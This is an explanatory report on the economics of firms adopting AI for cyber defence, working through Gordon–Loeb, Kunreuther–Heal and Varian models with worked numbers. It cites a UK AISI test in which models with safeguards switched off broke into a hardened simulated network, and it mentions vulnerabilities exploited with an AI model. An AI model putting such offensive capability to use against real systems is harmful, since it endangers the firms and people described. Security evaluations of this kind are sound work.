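# Firms' incentives to adopt AI for defensive security

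## What does a firm decide when it considers AI for its defence?

Defensive AI is AI that a firm uses to protect its own systems or the products it sells. It includes programs that search software for flaws, write repairs, watch a network for intruders and act against any they find. Machine learning has sorted spam and flagged odd network traffic for many years. The newer tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can carry out long technical tasks with little human guidance. A firm will use them only if the people who control its budget and its computers have a reason to, but those people may lose little when an attack succeeds.

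Suppose a company sells appointment software to dental clinics. A programmer forgot to check what people type into the search box, so a certain line of text makes the program display every patient's record. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. The line of text is an exploit, the means of using the flaw. If a thief uses it to copy a clinic's records, the clinic has suffered a breach. The company can then send out a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but the patch protects only the clinics that install it. The others may be worse off than before, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it fixes.

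Some vulnerabilities have no patch, such as a factory password that a clinic never changed on its administrator account. Only the clinic can deal with that. Remediation is all the work between learning of a vulnerability and being safe from it: checking that the flaw is real, fixing it, testing the fix, and installing it.

The company in the example is a software maker, and the clinic is an operator, a firm that runs the software in its own business. They face different decisions about defensive AI. The maker has the source code (the text its programmers wrote), so it can look for flaws before selling the software, and one fix can protect every customer. It pays for the search, though, while its customers get most of the added safety. The operator usually cannot change the program, but it can install patches, tighten settings, monitor its network and remove intruders. Many firms are both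 makers and operators. A bank, for example, writes its own phone app and runs hundreds of programs that other companies wrote.

### What the tools do and what they need

Defensive AI does four jobs, and for each of them the firm has to supply things that do not come with the tool.

| Job | Data | Access | Staff | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Source code or the finished program; a list of what the firm runs | A copy of the system to test against | Engineers who can tell a real flaw from a false report | Permission to test, including on suppliers' products |
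| Writing fixes | Source code, and tests that show whether the program still works | The store where programmers keep their code | Programmers to review each change | Someone who may approve and release the change |
| Detecting intrusions | Records of sign-ins, network traffic and activity on each machine | Permission to read all of these, cloud services included | Analysts to check the alerts | The right to question whoever owns a suspect system |
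| Responding | The same records, plus what depends on each machine | Power to disconnect machines and lock accounts | People on call | Agreement in advance on what to shut off without asking |

The data and access columns matter more than a buyer might expect. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation published in June by the US National Academies, ties the strength of AI-driven defence to how well defenders can see their own infrastructure. A firm has, or could have, a full view of its own machines that an outsider would struggle to match. The consultation's hope of a lasting advantage for defence rests on this difference. A firm cannot yet use that advantage if it has no current list of its computers, or if its records are scattered among departments that do not share them.

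Two of the jobs, writing fixes and responding, change live systems. A bad fix can stop a payment service, and a response to a false alarm can lock hospital staff out of their systems. A firm may therefore let an AI tool read its records but not let it disconnect anything without a person's approval. The tool's speed then helps only until it has to wait for that approval.

### Buying, running and acting

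Adopting defensive AI involves three steps: buying a tool, running it on real systems, and acting on what it reports. A firm can stop after the first or second step. Each step requires different resources. Buying a tool takes money and, for the strongest models, sometimes an invitation. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic provided its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations (United States Cybersecurity Magazine, 2026). Running a tool requires data and access. Acting on its reports requires staff time and someone willing to interrupt the business.

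Two simulated attacks on American organisations show how much the last step matters. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran them at the same time and with nearly identical methods, against a water utility and a government-services organisation, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*. Staff at the water utility caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026; a SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks). Nobody at the other organisation responded, and the testers eventually read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

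The second organisation had detection tools that raised alerts, but its analysts were working through thousands of routine ones. Cyber Security News reported that they also had no set procedure for escalating suspicions and little authority to act, and that they dismissed real alerts as false when they could not work out who owned the system in question. An AI tool that sorts alerts might well have helped with the volume, but the analysts would still not have known whom to contact or been allowed to disconnect a server.

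This is weak evidence about firms in general, because it concerns only two organisations and neither was tested for its use of AI. After the stronger one stopped the first intrusion, CISA continued the test as if an attacker were already inside and took full control there too, as eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* explains. Still, the contrast between the two is a reason to read adoption figures with care. Scoop's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026) reports the World Economic Forum's figure that 77% of organisations already use AI in their cyber operations, which could include organisations at any of the three steps.

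### Who decides

In a large firm, the decision usually involves several people. The security chief, often called the chief information security officer, proposes the tools and takes much of the blame for a breach. The finance chief weighs the request against other uses of the money. The board of directors sets how much risk the firm will accept and answers to shareholders for the result. The engineers who keep the systems running normally install the patches, and their own managers may judge them mainly by whether the systems stay up. In a small firm such as a dental clinic, the owner fills all of these roles and probably leaves the matter to an outside contractor.

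The people involved in this decision want somewhat different things, and what suits one of them may do little for the firm. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because doing so lowers their chance of being fired when things go wrong. He gave no figures for how common this is. If it is at all common, it matters for defensive AI, because a well-known product gives a manager that protection from the day of purchase, whether or not anyone acts on its reports.

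### The economics of security

Anderson's paper helped to found the economics of information security, though he later wrote in *Security Economics* that the field's origins were more complex. Its central claim was that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical weakness. Five years later, in a 2006 *Science* review, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore wrote that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does.

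Both works open with a case about cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The rule about who paid therefore seems to have changed how well banks used their money, and ranking them by security spending would have put them in the wrong order. A comparison between countries can't rule out other differences between their banks, and Anderson argued from cases like this one without counting failures, so "at least as much" is best taken as an informed judgment.

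Economists would call the British banks' carelessness moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others, so the firm does not consider it when deciding. Anderson borrowed an example from Varian in which people would gladly spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon.

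Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other about what is being sold. Most buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so they will not pay extra for security, and makers have little reason to spend money on it. Anderson and Moore add that makers often do not know how secure their own products are either.

### Why the question is urgent in late 2026

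The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can readily reduce the steps and time an attacker needs to scout a target, find a flaw, write the exploit and deceive staff. Monitoring systems, checking alerts and installing patches are harder to speed up, because several teams have to coordinate and a careless change can cause damage. Over a longer period, they think AI could shift the balance towards defenders if investment and coordination continue.

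Arithmetic in Anderson's 2001 paper helps to show how an advantage could go first to one side and then to the other. He imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which appears on average once per billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000. (Anderson printed 100,000, an error in the defender's favour.) The chance that the defender has already found the attacker's flaw is therefore about 1 in 100.

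On the same assumptions, if AI multiplies both sides' testing by 100, the defender finds about 63% of all the flaws. The attacker finds about 100 flaws, of which about 37 are still unknown to the defender, so equal progress has left the attacker much better off. If AI multiplies testing by 1,000 instead, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and the 1,000 that the attacker finds will most likely include none that the defender has missed.

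The model is crude because it treats every flaw as equally hard to find and assumes that every flaw the defender knows about gets removed. Anderson did not believe the second assumption even in 2001. He joked that the software maker would have started ignoring the defender's reports because there were so many.

Test results published on 1 December 2026 indicate how cheap attacks have become. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168, according to Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them more access than intended. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no human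 or AI defenders were responding to the attack. The result therefore applies most directly to a firm that has bought protection but has no defenders responding to attacks.

A National Academies consultation compares the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when firms connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Buyers could see what a new system did but not easily how safe it was, and security came second. Large breaches eventually led to better programming practice, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The consultation concludes that the gap between adoption and security will close only when regulation, markets and professional norms reward security. It adds that society now depends far more on computers and that AI is spreading faster than the internet did. In the news release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity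 Risks* (Galvin, 2026), co-author Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University warned that without incentives aligned to security outcomes, security will keep getting less attention than the deployment of new capability.

The parallel shows that incentives changed after the damage more clearly than it shows which change did the most good. The consultation calls for "new incentives and coordination mechanisms", but its terms of reference excluded formal recommendations. *The economics of cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) had already listed four options: safety rules fixed in advance, liability once harm has occurred, disclosure of information, and liability for intermediaries.

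## When does defensive AI pay for the firm that buys it?

All four options that Moore listed would change how much a firm gains by protecting itself. They are easier to judge if we know how much protection a firm would buy without intervention. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model of that choice. It treats security like any other purchase, worth making only while it saves more than it costs.

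### The Gordon–Loeb model

Suppose a firm has a probability v of suffering a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and would lose L dollars in that breach. Its expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the breach probability to S(z,v), so the firm's total expected cost is

S(z,v)L + z

and the firm should choose the z that makes this sum smallest. L covers only what the firm itself loses and leaves out harm to its customers or anyone else.

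Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore stop spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar. If even the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

To say how much a firm should spend, they needed a formula for S, and they tried two classes:

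- Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- Class II: S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

In both, α measures how much protection a dollar buys, so a better tool means a larger α.

For class I, the optimal spending is z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α. It never exceeds a fraction (β/(β+1))^(β+1) of the expected loss. This limit is 25% when β = 1 and about 30% when β = 2, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows.

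Class II can be written as S = v·e^(−kz), where k = −α ln v, so each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The best spending is ln(kvL)/k. Divided by vL, this becomes ln(x)/x, where x = kvL, and its maximum is again 1/e. Under either formula, then, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, and usually a good deal less.

The two classes imply different spending on very weak systems. Under class I, the weaker the system, the more the firm should spend on it. Under class II, k shrinks towards zero as v approaches 1, so protecting a very weak system costs more than it saves. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, Gordon and Loeb calculate that spending pays under class II only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. A firm with decades-old programs and no list of its computers may be above that range, because closing one way in hardly matters when there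 are fifty others. A firm cannot use the model to work out which class describes it.

The 37% ceiling depends on the formula used for how spending reduces risk. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered a threat that the firm can remove completely for a fixed sum b, where spending z lowers the risk from v to S = v(1 − z/b)^n. When n is just above 2, the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss, and a small adjustment makes the curve satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. If the smoothness requirement is relaxed slightly, n can approach 1 and the share approaches 100%. Each dollar then removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all of them are. A later article, *Investing in Cybersecurity*, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended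 the 37% limit to a large family of functions, and that the counterexamples arise where Lelarge's assumptions fail.

This could matter for defensive AI because watching a network is ongoing work, and each extra dollar spent on it probably adds less protection than the last. Replacing the one old program that causes most of a firm's risk is a one-time job, and might justify spending far more than 37% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's other result, that a firm should always spend less than its whole expected loss, still holds but is much less useful for setting a budget. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's classes describes any real system.

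### Two firms

Take class I with β = 1, so that S = v/(αz + 1). The best spending is then

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

or nothing at all if αvL is 1 or less. The product αvL has a simple meaning: it is the expected loss that the first dollar saves.

Firm A has a 40% chance of a breach that would cost it $5 million. Firm B has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million. For both, α starts at 0.000005 per dollar, and better AI doubles it to 0.00001.

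| Case | Breach probability with no new spending | Best spending | Breach probability after spending | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, current tools | 40% | $432,000 | 12.6% | $1,065,000 |
| Firm A, α doubled | 40% | $347,000 | 8.9% | $794,000 |
| Firm B, current tools | 10% | $0 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Firm B, α doubled | 10% | $0 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Firm B, risk tripled, current tools | 30% | $45,000 | 24.5% | $290,000 |
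| Firm B, risk tripled, α doubled | 30% | $73,000 | 17.3% | $246,000 |

Firm A gains about $270,000 from the better tools, partly because it spends less on security. Better tools reduce a firm's spending if αvL, the amount saved by the first dollar spent, is already above 4, and raise it if αvL is below 4. For Firm A, αvL is 10. A shrinking security budget can therefore mean that a firm has adopted defensive AI and is safer as a result, much as American banks once had less fraud on smaller security budgets.

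Firm B's first dollar saves 50 cents. Doubling α brings this to exactly one dollar, which still gives the firm no reason to buy. A fourfold improvement would lead it to spend about $21,000, but no tool, however good, would lead it to spend more than $25,000 while its risk stayed at 10%. Tripling the risk brings it in even with the old tools. (Gordon and Loeb count more frequent attacks as a rise in L, because they define v as the chance that an attack succeeds. In this formula only the product vL affects spending, so the answer is the same.)

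The table leaves out set-up costs. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm already had some security staff and basic protection, and they noted that a large enough fixed cost would stop it from investing. A small firm may have to list its machines and hire a contractor before an AI tool is useful. Once its risk has tripled, Firm B gains only about $10,000 from spending on the old tools, so a set-up cost above that would stop it from investing. With the better tools, it gains about $54,000. Better tools alone may not lead small firms to invest, but once attackers have increased the risk, better tools can determine whether a small firm is able to respond.

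### Why attackers left weak firms alone

The model takes the number of attacks as given, but criminals choose whom to attack. Their choices help explain why a badly defended firm could have a breach probability as low as 10%.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that not everyone can need to block every possible attack, despite the common rule in computer security that a defender must do so because the attacker will use whichever one remains. Even if there were two million attackers, the internet's two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one. An attacker who wants money must also expect to earn more than the attack costs, counting the failures. Most people ignore most security advice and come to no regular harm. Herley's explanation was that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted".

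Attacks such as spam and self-spreading viruses scale, meaning that they can reach twice as many victims at almost no extra cost. Everyone needs protection from them. Most other attacks require effort for each victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a password based on the name of the owner's dog. An attacker who knew the name might occasionally get into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

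The attacker also has to find the right victims, which Herley showed is hard. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that an attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 pays off. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Few signs are that good. Medical screening draws on decades of research and millions of cases, yet in the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

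If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a tenth, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 200 pays off, so a sign that is 50 times as common is enough. Some firms that were not worth attacking at the old cost also become profitable, which makes victims easier to find. Firm B was protected largely because nobody had a reason to pick it out, and this protection weakens even if Firm B changes nothing.

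Even if break-ins become cheaper, criminals still have to turn access into money, which Herley thought was usually the hard part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need people to pass the money on, and those people are hard to recruit. But his examples mostly concern consumers' accounts from the early 2010s. A company that cannot operate until it recovers its files may pay a ransom directly, so this difficulty protects firms less than it protects individuals.

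### Murphy and Stone on the marginal attack

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply this reasoning to what they call trailing-edge organisations: firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They attribute these firms' low security spending partly to inertia and partly to a reasonable bet that attackers would not bother with them. They cite UK government figures from 2025 to show that weak practice is common. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

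They argue that AI removes three limits on the number of attacks. Each attacker can attempt more, because AI can do work that used to take up a skilled person's time. People without much technical knowledge can also carry out attacks. And investigators lose some of the clues they use to identify attackers, such as working hours and reused code, so punishment is less likely. AI also shortens the time between a patch's release and the first attack on firms that have not installed it. While building a test of AI hacking ability, one of the two authors exploited several serious vulnerabilities within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published descriptions of the vulnerabilities and the programs' public change records.

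The AISI test's median of $168 per break-in supports the claim about cost. If one attempt in 20 earned money, an attacker paying that price would need $3,360 from each success to cover the attempts. Finding victims and collecting the money would cost extra. A laboratory test cannot show whether criminals have turned to small firms because attacks are cheaper.

Garg and Dev, in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, agree that AI will probably bring more criminals and more kinds of crime. They also expect it to narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, because defenders who must guard everything start at a disadvantage and so have more to gain from automation. Their position paper has no data or formal model, and the hypothesis depends on defenders using the new tools, which Murphy and Stone doubt they will do. Whether the technology favours attack or defence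 makes little difference to a firm that does not invest.

A firm that offers attackers little expected profit can still suffer a large loss. The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and, by Murphy and Stone's account, caused more than $4 billion in losses, yet its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

### Does spending follow damage?

Murphy and Stone predict that most trailing-edge firms will increase their spending only after an attack has hurt them. The Gordon–Loeb model, by contrast, implies that Firm B should spend as soon as its risk rises, even if no attack has hurt it yet. But Firm B has to notice the increase, and a firm that has never had a breach may have no good way to estimate v.

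The evidence for the prediction is thin. Murphy and Stone rely on a 2025 IBM report for the general claim that companies spend much more after a successful attack. Spending could rise after a breach for several reasons. The firm may have learned that its risk was higher than it thought, customers or regulators may have demanded more spending, or most of the increase may be for repairs. Separating these explanations would require comparing firms that suffered attacks with similar firms that did not.

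The main case, the credit-reporting company Equifax, only partly fits the prediction. In 2017, attackers took records on about 148 million Americans through a flaw for which a patch already existed. A direct competitor, Experian, had suffered an attack of similar size a few years earlier, and Equifax's own audit had found eight deficiencies in how it handled patches. Equifax completely rebuilt its security division after the breach, as predicted. But it had already spent two years on a modernisation plan and failed to meet several of the plan's main goals, so it had been unable to finish the work rather than waiting for damage before starting.

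British survey data provide a weak test of whether firms react to danger in advance. According to techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 72% of businesses said cyber security was a high priority for their senior management, the same as a year earlier. Attackers' tools improved over that year, so the unchanged figure is consistent with the view that firms do not react in advance. Stated priorities can also differ from practice, since fewer than half as many businesses had a two-week patching policy. But the figure measures opinions rather than spending, and the interviews for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) took place between August and December 2025, before the most capable hacking models of 2026 appeared.

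A better test would follow the same firms for several years. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) does this, but it covers only medium and large businesses and high-income charities, so even a clear result would not show what small firms like Firm B do. For now, the prediction is plausible but not established.

Murphy and Stone expect a wave of attacks to send many firms looking for the same scarce security staff at once, and some of the necessary changes take years. If they are right, firms that wait will lose more than the cost of the first breach. In the model, α would fall for late buyers just as v rose. Murphy and Stone also cite a 2014 study of healthcare organisations by Kwon and Johnson, which found that voluntary spending before an incident was the strongest indicator of good security results.

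### When stronger AI leads a firm to use less of it

So far, a better tool has never made a firm worse off, because the firm could always decline it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes a case in which better AI leads a firm to use less AI. The paper models how a firm protects the AI systems it uses for ordinary business, not how it uses AI for defense.

The firm chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on securing it. More capable AI, which Choi labels θ, makes the firm more productive. It also does more damage if an attacker takes it over, because firms tend to give stronger systems wider access to data and more freedom to act. A second quantity, λ, measures how severe a breach would be for this firm. Once security spending is worthwhile, the best amount of AI use is

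θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where μ stands for how well the firm is organised to benefit from AI. If λ is 1 or less, better AI never reduces use. If λ is greater than 1, use falls as capability rises until θ equals λ, and only then starts to grow. With μ = 2 and λ = 2, for instance, use falls from 1.50 at θ = 0.5 to 1.00 at θ = 2, and has recovered only to 1.10 at θ = 3.

Choi assigns values of λ to industries from IBM's figures on the average cost of a breach, with healthcare at 2.00 and retail at 0.71. These values are illustrative and do not estimate how much AI any hospital or shop will use. The result also depends on the assumption that stronger AI comes with wider access. If a firm gives each system only the access that its task needs, the effect disappears. However, in a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary.

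Defensive AI also needs wide access, and a tool that can read every sign-in record and disconnect any machine would be valuable for an attacker to capture. A cautious security chief might therefore hesitate over a stronger tool for the reason Choi describes. But the threshold at θ = λ does not carry over, because a stronger defensive tool should also make a breach less likely, and Choi's model leaves out that benefit.

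### Paying by use

Suppliers often charge for large language models by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Paying by use lets a small firm buy a little protection, whereas the minimum fee for an annual licence is a fixed cost that can deter it from buying any.

A firm that pays per use can judge each use separately. A $200 scan of a program pays for Firm A if it lowers the chance of a breach by at least 0.004 percentage points. Firm B has a fifth as much to lose, so the scan has to lower its chance by at least 0.02 points. Paying per use suits scanning because a firm can scan a program only when it changes. It doesn't suit network monitoring, because the tool has to read records on quiet days too, and the bill depends on the volume of records rather than the level of danger. Murphy and Stone warn that the running cost of continual monitoring could be substantial and could slow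 adoption. But they expect prices to fall for AI that writes and reviews code, because demand for it goes far beyond security.

If usage charges were the whole cost of defensive AI, halving the price would have the same effect as doubling α. Firm A would spend about 20% less on defensive AI but use about 60% more of it. Attackers would also benefit from lower prices, and they can stop paying once they have found one way in.

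Usage charges are rarely the whole cost, since people have to check what the tool reports and act on it. Suppose the charges make up a quarter of the cost of each unit of protection and staff time the rest. Halving the charges then raises α by only about 14%, and making the tool free raises it by a third. With a free tool, Firm B's first dollar of spending at its original 10% risk would save 67 cents instead of 50. The firm still wouldn't use the tool, because it would save less than it spent on staff time.

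## Who bears the losses from a breach, and how does that distort spending?

A firm that follows the Gordon–Loeb model exactly can still spend too little on security from everyone else's point of view, because the model's loss term, L, includes only the firm's own loss. If a thief copies a clinic's records, the patients may suffer fraud or embarrassment that never appears in the clinic's accounts.

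Suppose a breach would cost Firm A $5 million and its customers and suppliers another $5 million. The firm still has a 40% chance of a breach before any new spending and uses the current tools (α = 0.000005).

| | What Firm A chooses | What is best for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $432,000 | $694,000 |
| Breach probability | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Expected cost to Firm A, spending included | $1,065,000 | $1,142,000 |
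| Expected cost to others | $632,000 | $447,000 |
| Total | $1,697,000 | $1,589,000 |

The extra $262,000 of spending would save Firm A $185,000 in expected losses and save the others the same amount combined. Firm A stops at $432,000 because it would have to pay the full $262,000 to save itself only $185,000.

A small firm may spend nothing on protection that would be worthwhile once others' losses are counted. Firm B, which has a 10% chance of losing $1 million, spends nothing even if a breach there would also cost others $3 million. In that case, the best spending for everyone would be about $83,000. Doubling α narrows the gap between actual and best spending at Firm A from $262,000 to $185,000, but widens it at Firm B from $83,000 to $100,000, because more protection becomes worth buying and the firm still buys none. Better defensive AI can therefore increase the amount of worthwhile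 protection that firms don't buy.

Losses to others can be far larger than in these examples. In 2021 attackers used four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into more than 30,000 American organisations. Khalid, in *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage*, cites an estimate of $2.5 billion for the customers' losses, while Microsoft's losses were mainly damage to its reputation and the cost of writing patches. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through an update to an accounting program and, by a White House estimate, did more than $10 billion of damage, much of it to companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. Khalid concludes that the accounting program's maker had underinvested in security, but doesn't give figures for how much it had spent or how much damage more spending would have prevented. Many victims had also left a patch uninstalled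 for months, so the maker's choices were only part of the cause.

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its factories, so its suppliers lost orders even though their own computers still worked. Defensive AI at a supplier could not have prevented that loss. The British government then guaranteed a loan to Jaguar Land Rover. Such help can create moral hazard. If Firm A expected the state to absorb $1 million of its $5 million loss, its best level of security spending would fall from $432,000 to about $366,000. A loan guarantee helps a company less than absorbing its losses, because the company still has to repay the loan and mainly gains easier access to cash. The effect also depends on whether other firms expect the same treatment, and a large manufacturer has more reason to expect it than a dental clinic. Governments are most tempted to step in when many suppliers would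 suffer, so the firms whose breaches do the most harm to others may also be the most likely to be rescued.

### When one firm's risk depends on another's

A supplier can lose orders without suffering a breach, and it can suffer a breach that began on a customer's network. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies such situations, in which one firm's risk depends on how well other firms defend themselves. Its first example is an airline that screens the bags it checks in but may still load a bomb transferred from another airline, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988.

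The simplest case has two identical firms. Each can pay c for protection that removes every risk arising in its own systems. An unprotected firm has a probability p of a breach that starts in its own systems and costs it L. If the other firm is unprotected, there is also a probability q that a breach will spread from it, which a firm's own protection does nothing to stop. A second breach adds nothing to the loss.

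If the partner has protection, buying it saves the firm pL. If the partner has none, buying it saves only pL(1 − q), because with probability q the firm will suffer the loss anyway. There are therefore three possible outcomes:

- If c is below pL(1 − q), both firms invest, whatever each expects of the other.
- If c is above pL, neither invests.
- If c lies between the two, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Both investing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone, and so is neither investing.

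Kunreuther and Heal's figures are p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. The table gives Firm 1's expected cost.

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | 185 | 285 |
| Firm 1 does not | 200 | 280 |

Two firms that distrust each other can be stuck with costs of 280 each when each could face only 185. A credible promise between them would be enough to move both to the lower cost.

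The trap gets worse with more firms, because one infected computer can infect all the others on its network, whereas a bomb can destroy only one aircraft. With n firms, the cost below which a firm invests even if nobody else does becomes pL(1 − q)^(n−1). On the same figures, this threshold drops from 180 with two firms to 77 with ten and about 1 with fifty, while the upper limit stays at 200. In a group of fifty unprotected firms, a tool would have to be almost free before the first firm bought it, although each would pay up to 200 if the others had already bought it.

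This discouragement depends on the assumption that a second breach adds no further loss. If losses add up, protection saves pL whatever the partner does, and the discouragement disappears. Whether losses add up depends on the type of harm. A firm that pays two ransoms loses twice, but once a thief has published a customer list, a second leak of it does little further harm.

The incentive to buy also depends on what the tool protects against. A program that searches a firm's own code for flaws does little about an infection arriving from a partner, so it fits Kunreuther and Heal's model. A program that monitors the internal network and isolates infected machines might stop breaches whether they start at the firm or at a partner. If it stopped all of them, it would save the firm 280 when the partner had no protection and 200 when the partner did, so a careless partner would give the firm more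 reason to buy. On this reasoning, detection and response tools should spread more readily than code scanners among firms with badly defended partners.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a gloomier result for financial institutions. Their Theorem 5.22 concerns institutions linked in a network, where a compromise can spread from one to the next and weakens by a factor t at each step. Each institution chooses to spend an amount on prevention proportional to M, which counts the initial harm to it and the routes by which a compromise there can come back to harm it. The best amount for the whole network is proportional to a larger number, z, which counts the routes to every institution. Each institution therefore underspends by an amount proportional to z − M, which measures its reach to others.

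Suppose a payments company could pass a compromise to ten banks, none of which could pass it on or send it back, with t = 0.3. For the company, M = 1 and z = 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, so it chooses a quarter of the prevention that would be best for the group, provided that the best level is short of complete prevention. Each bank has M = z = 1 and chooses the right amount. A supervisor who looked only at average spending would miss the problem, because nearly all of the shortfall is at the payments company.

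A promise would achieve nothing in this model, since each institution's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the shortfall closes only if someone cuts the connections between institutions or requires a minimum level of prevention. They differ from Kunreuther and Heal largely because risks in their model add up, so one institution's carelessness never makes another's prevention pointless. The paper supports the claim that well-connected firms underspend, but it is preliminary and its numerical values are illustrative, so it doesn't show how much any real bank underspends.

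### Libraries, supply chains and threat-sharing groups

How much a careless firm harms others also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three cases in which each firm chooses how much effort to put into a shared system. The chance that the system works depends on the sum of the efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot, or best effort).

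The outcome depends on each firm's benefit–cost ratio, which is what it gains from a working system divided by what a unit of effort costs it. Under both total effort and best effort, the firm with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free-ride, benefiting without contributing. Under weakest link, no firm gains by doing more than the least careful one, so the firm with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everybody.

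Adding firms affects the three cases differently. If the firms are identical, total effort stays the same as the group grows, although the amount that would be best for the group keeps rising. Identical firms in a weakest-link group can reach the best level for the group at any size if they trust each other to do so. When their costs differ, a larger group is less reliable because it is more likely to include a firm for which security is very expensive.

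Varian's illustrations were city walls and teams of programmers. The matches below are approximate, but they lead to distinct predictions about defensive AI.

| Shared system | Closest case | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A software library that many programs include | Best effort for finding a given flaw | A few large users run AI searches and most users run none |
| A supply chain that stops if one member stops | Weakest link | Better tools at strong firms help little until the weakest member adopts them |
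| A group that shares warnings of attacks | Total effort | Firms buy detection tools for themselves and contribute too little to the group |

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same library, each expects to lose $10,000 from a hidden flaw, and an AI search that would find and fix it costs $50,000. The search is worth $10 million to the group, but no single firm would pay for it. If one large user expected to lose $200,000, it would pay, and the other 999 would benefit for free. Cheaper AI helps a great deal because only one firm has to act. Once a search costs less than $10,000, any user has a reason to run it, though each may wait, hoping another will. Each user must still install the corrected version itself.

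If a carmaker has twenty suppliers whose failures are independent, nineteen with a 1% yearly chance of a stoppage and one with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one stops in a given year is about 34%. If the nineteen strong suppliers all halve their risk, it falls to 27%. If only the weak one halves its risk, it falls to 26%. The carmaker might therefore gain more by paying for its worst-defended supplier's tools than by improving the tools of all the others, and a high average rate of adoption among its suppliers is weak evidence that the chain is safe.

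Software suppliers fit the weakest-link case less well. In 2020, attackers took over a SolarWinds software update and used it to reach the company's customers, regardless of how much those customers had spent on keeping intruders out. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) points out that a customer's detection tools could help only afterwards, by limiting what the intruders did.

Bono's main result explains why shared warnings could be so valuable. A firm has N attack surfaces, or separate places where an attacker can try to get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The number γ measures how far signs of an attack on one surface help to detect attacks on the others, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). If the firm has to divide a fixed team of analysts among its surfaces, the attacker's relative advantage is multiplied by

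N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

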